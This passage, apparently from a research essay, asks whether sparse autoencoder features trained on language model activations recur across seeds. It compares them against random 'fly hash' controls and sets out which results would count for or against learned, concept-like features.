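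Trained SAEs agree with each other far more than that floor, but far from completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs agreed less than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

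Agreement between SAEs can also differ when other scores are similar. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million. One-unit probing scores were broadly similar at all three sizes. But the share of units with a close match in the largest run rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A close match meant a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions.

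The two SAEs may have started from the same weights, which would inflate these percentages. Ghosh and colleagues published three example pairs of matched units, and in two of the pairs both units had the same index in their respective SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights. In the control, two fly hashes built from the same seed agree perfectly without having learned anything, so a test of agreement needs independent starting weights.

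A better test than comparing directions is to run both SAEs on the same text and look for pairs of units, one from each, that fire on the same tokens. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same decoder and equally accurate reconstructions yet activate different units on the same input. On a million tokens, a typical unit fires about 2,170 times, and two unrelated units would coincide about five times if they fired independently. Real activations form clusters, so unrelated units will coincide more often. Running two fly hashes on the same text directly measures how often this happens by chance.

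Units that don't recur aren't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms of words. The unstable features still reflect small subspaces that recur across SAEs, but each SAE divides those subspaces up differently. Claims about recurring subspaces also need a random control. Any 2,304 random directions almost certainly span the entire activation space, so two hashes would agree perfectly if the subspaces being compared were large enough.

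### What would count for and against learned features

The clearest support for a trained SAE would be for it to beat the hash on one-unit probing, AutoInterp and attribute edits, with equal numbers of units and winners and the same form of output. The margins would have to exceed the variation between seeds, and the units responsible for them should reappear in independent runs. On one-unit probing, one of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders scored 0.65 and the matching trained SAE scored 0.70, so a gap of about 0.05 between the trained SAE and the hash would be unsurprising. A much larger gap would suggest that training only the threshold and decoder had helped the frozen SAEs.

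Codes that are partly random and partly learned could show where such a gain comes from. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trains SAEs in which each unit connects to a few entries chosen at random and then fixed, so only the connection strengths are learned. On Qwen2.5-3B, with seven connections per unit, this kept 84% of the dense SAE's score for preserving the language model's predictions, with 293 times fewer decoder weights. Mendoza-Smith did not test one-unit probing. If such a code matched a dense SAE there, learning how strongly to weight the inputs would matter more than learning which inputs to use.

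The case for learned features would weaken if the SAE scored well above the floor on all three tests and the hash came within noise of it on each. If both score near the floor on a test, that test can't show whether the learned features are better. A tie on AutoInterp would also need checking, because random units might match the SAE's average score by responding to single words. Heap and colleagues' entropy measure can check for that.

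The hash may preserve neighbours better than the SAE, and a classifier using all the hash's units may do as well as one using all the SAE's units. Neither result should count against the SAE, because both can occur without any single unit matching a concept.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an SAE's units represent concepts, so the concept tests are still needed. Principal components come out nearly the same in every run on enough data, yet few people would call each one a concept. If an SAE's units recurred reliably across runs but matched labelled concepts no better than random units, training would have found a stable structure in the activations, but that wouldn't justify the names people give the units.
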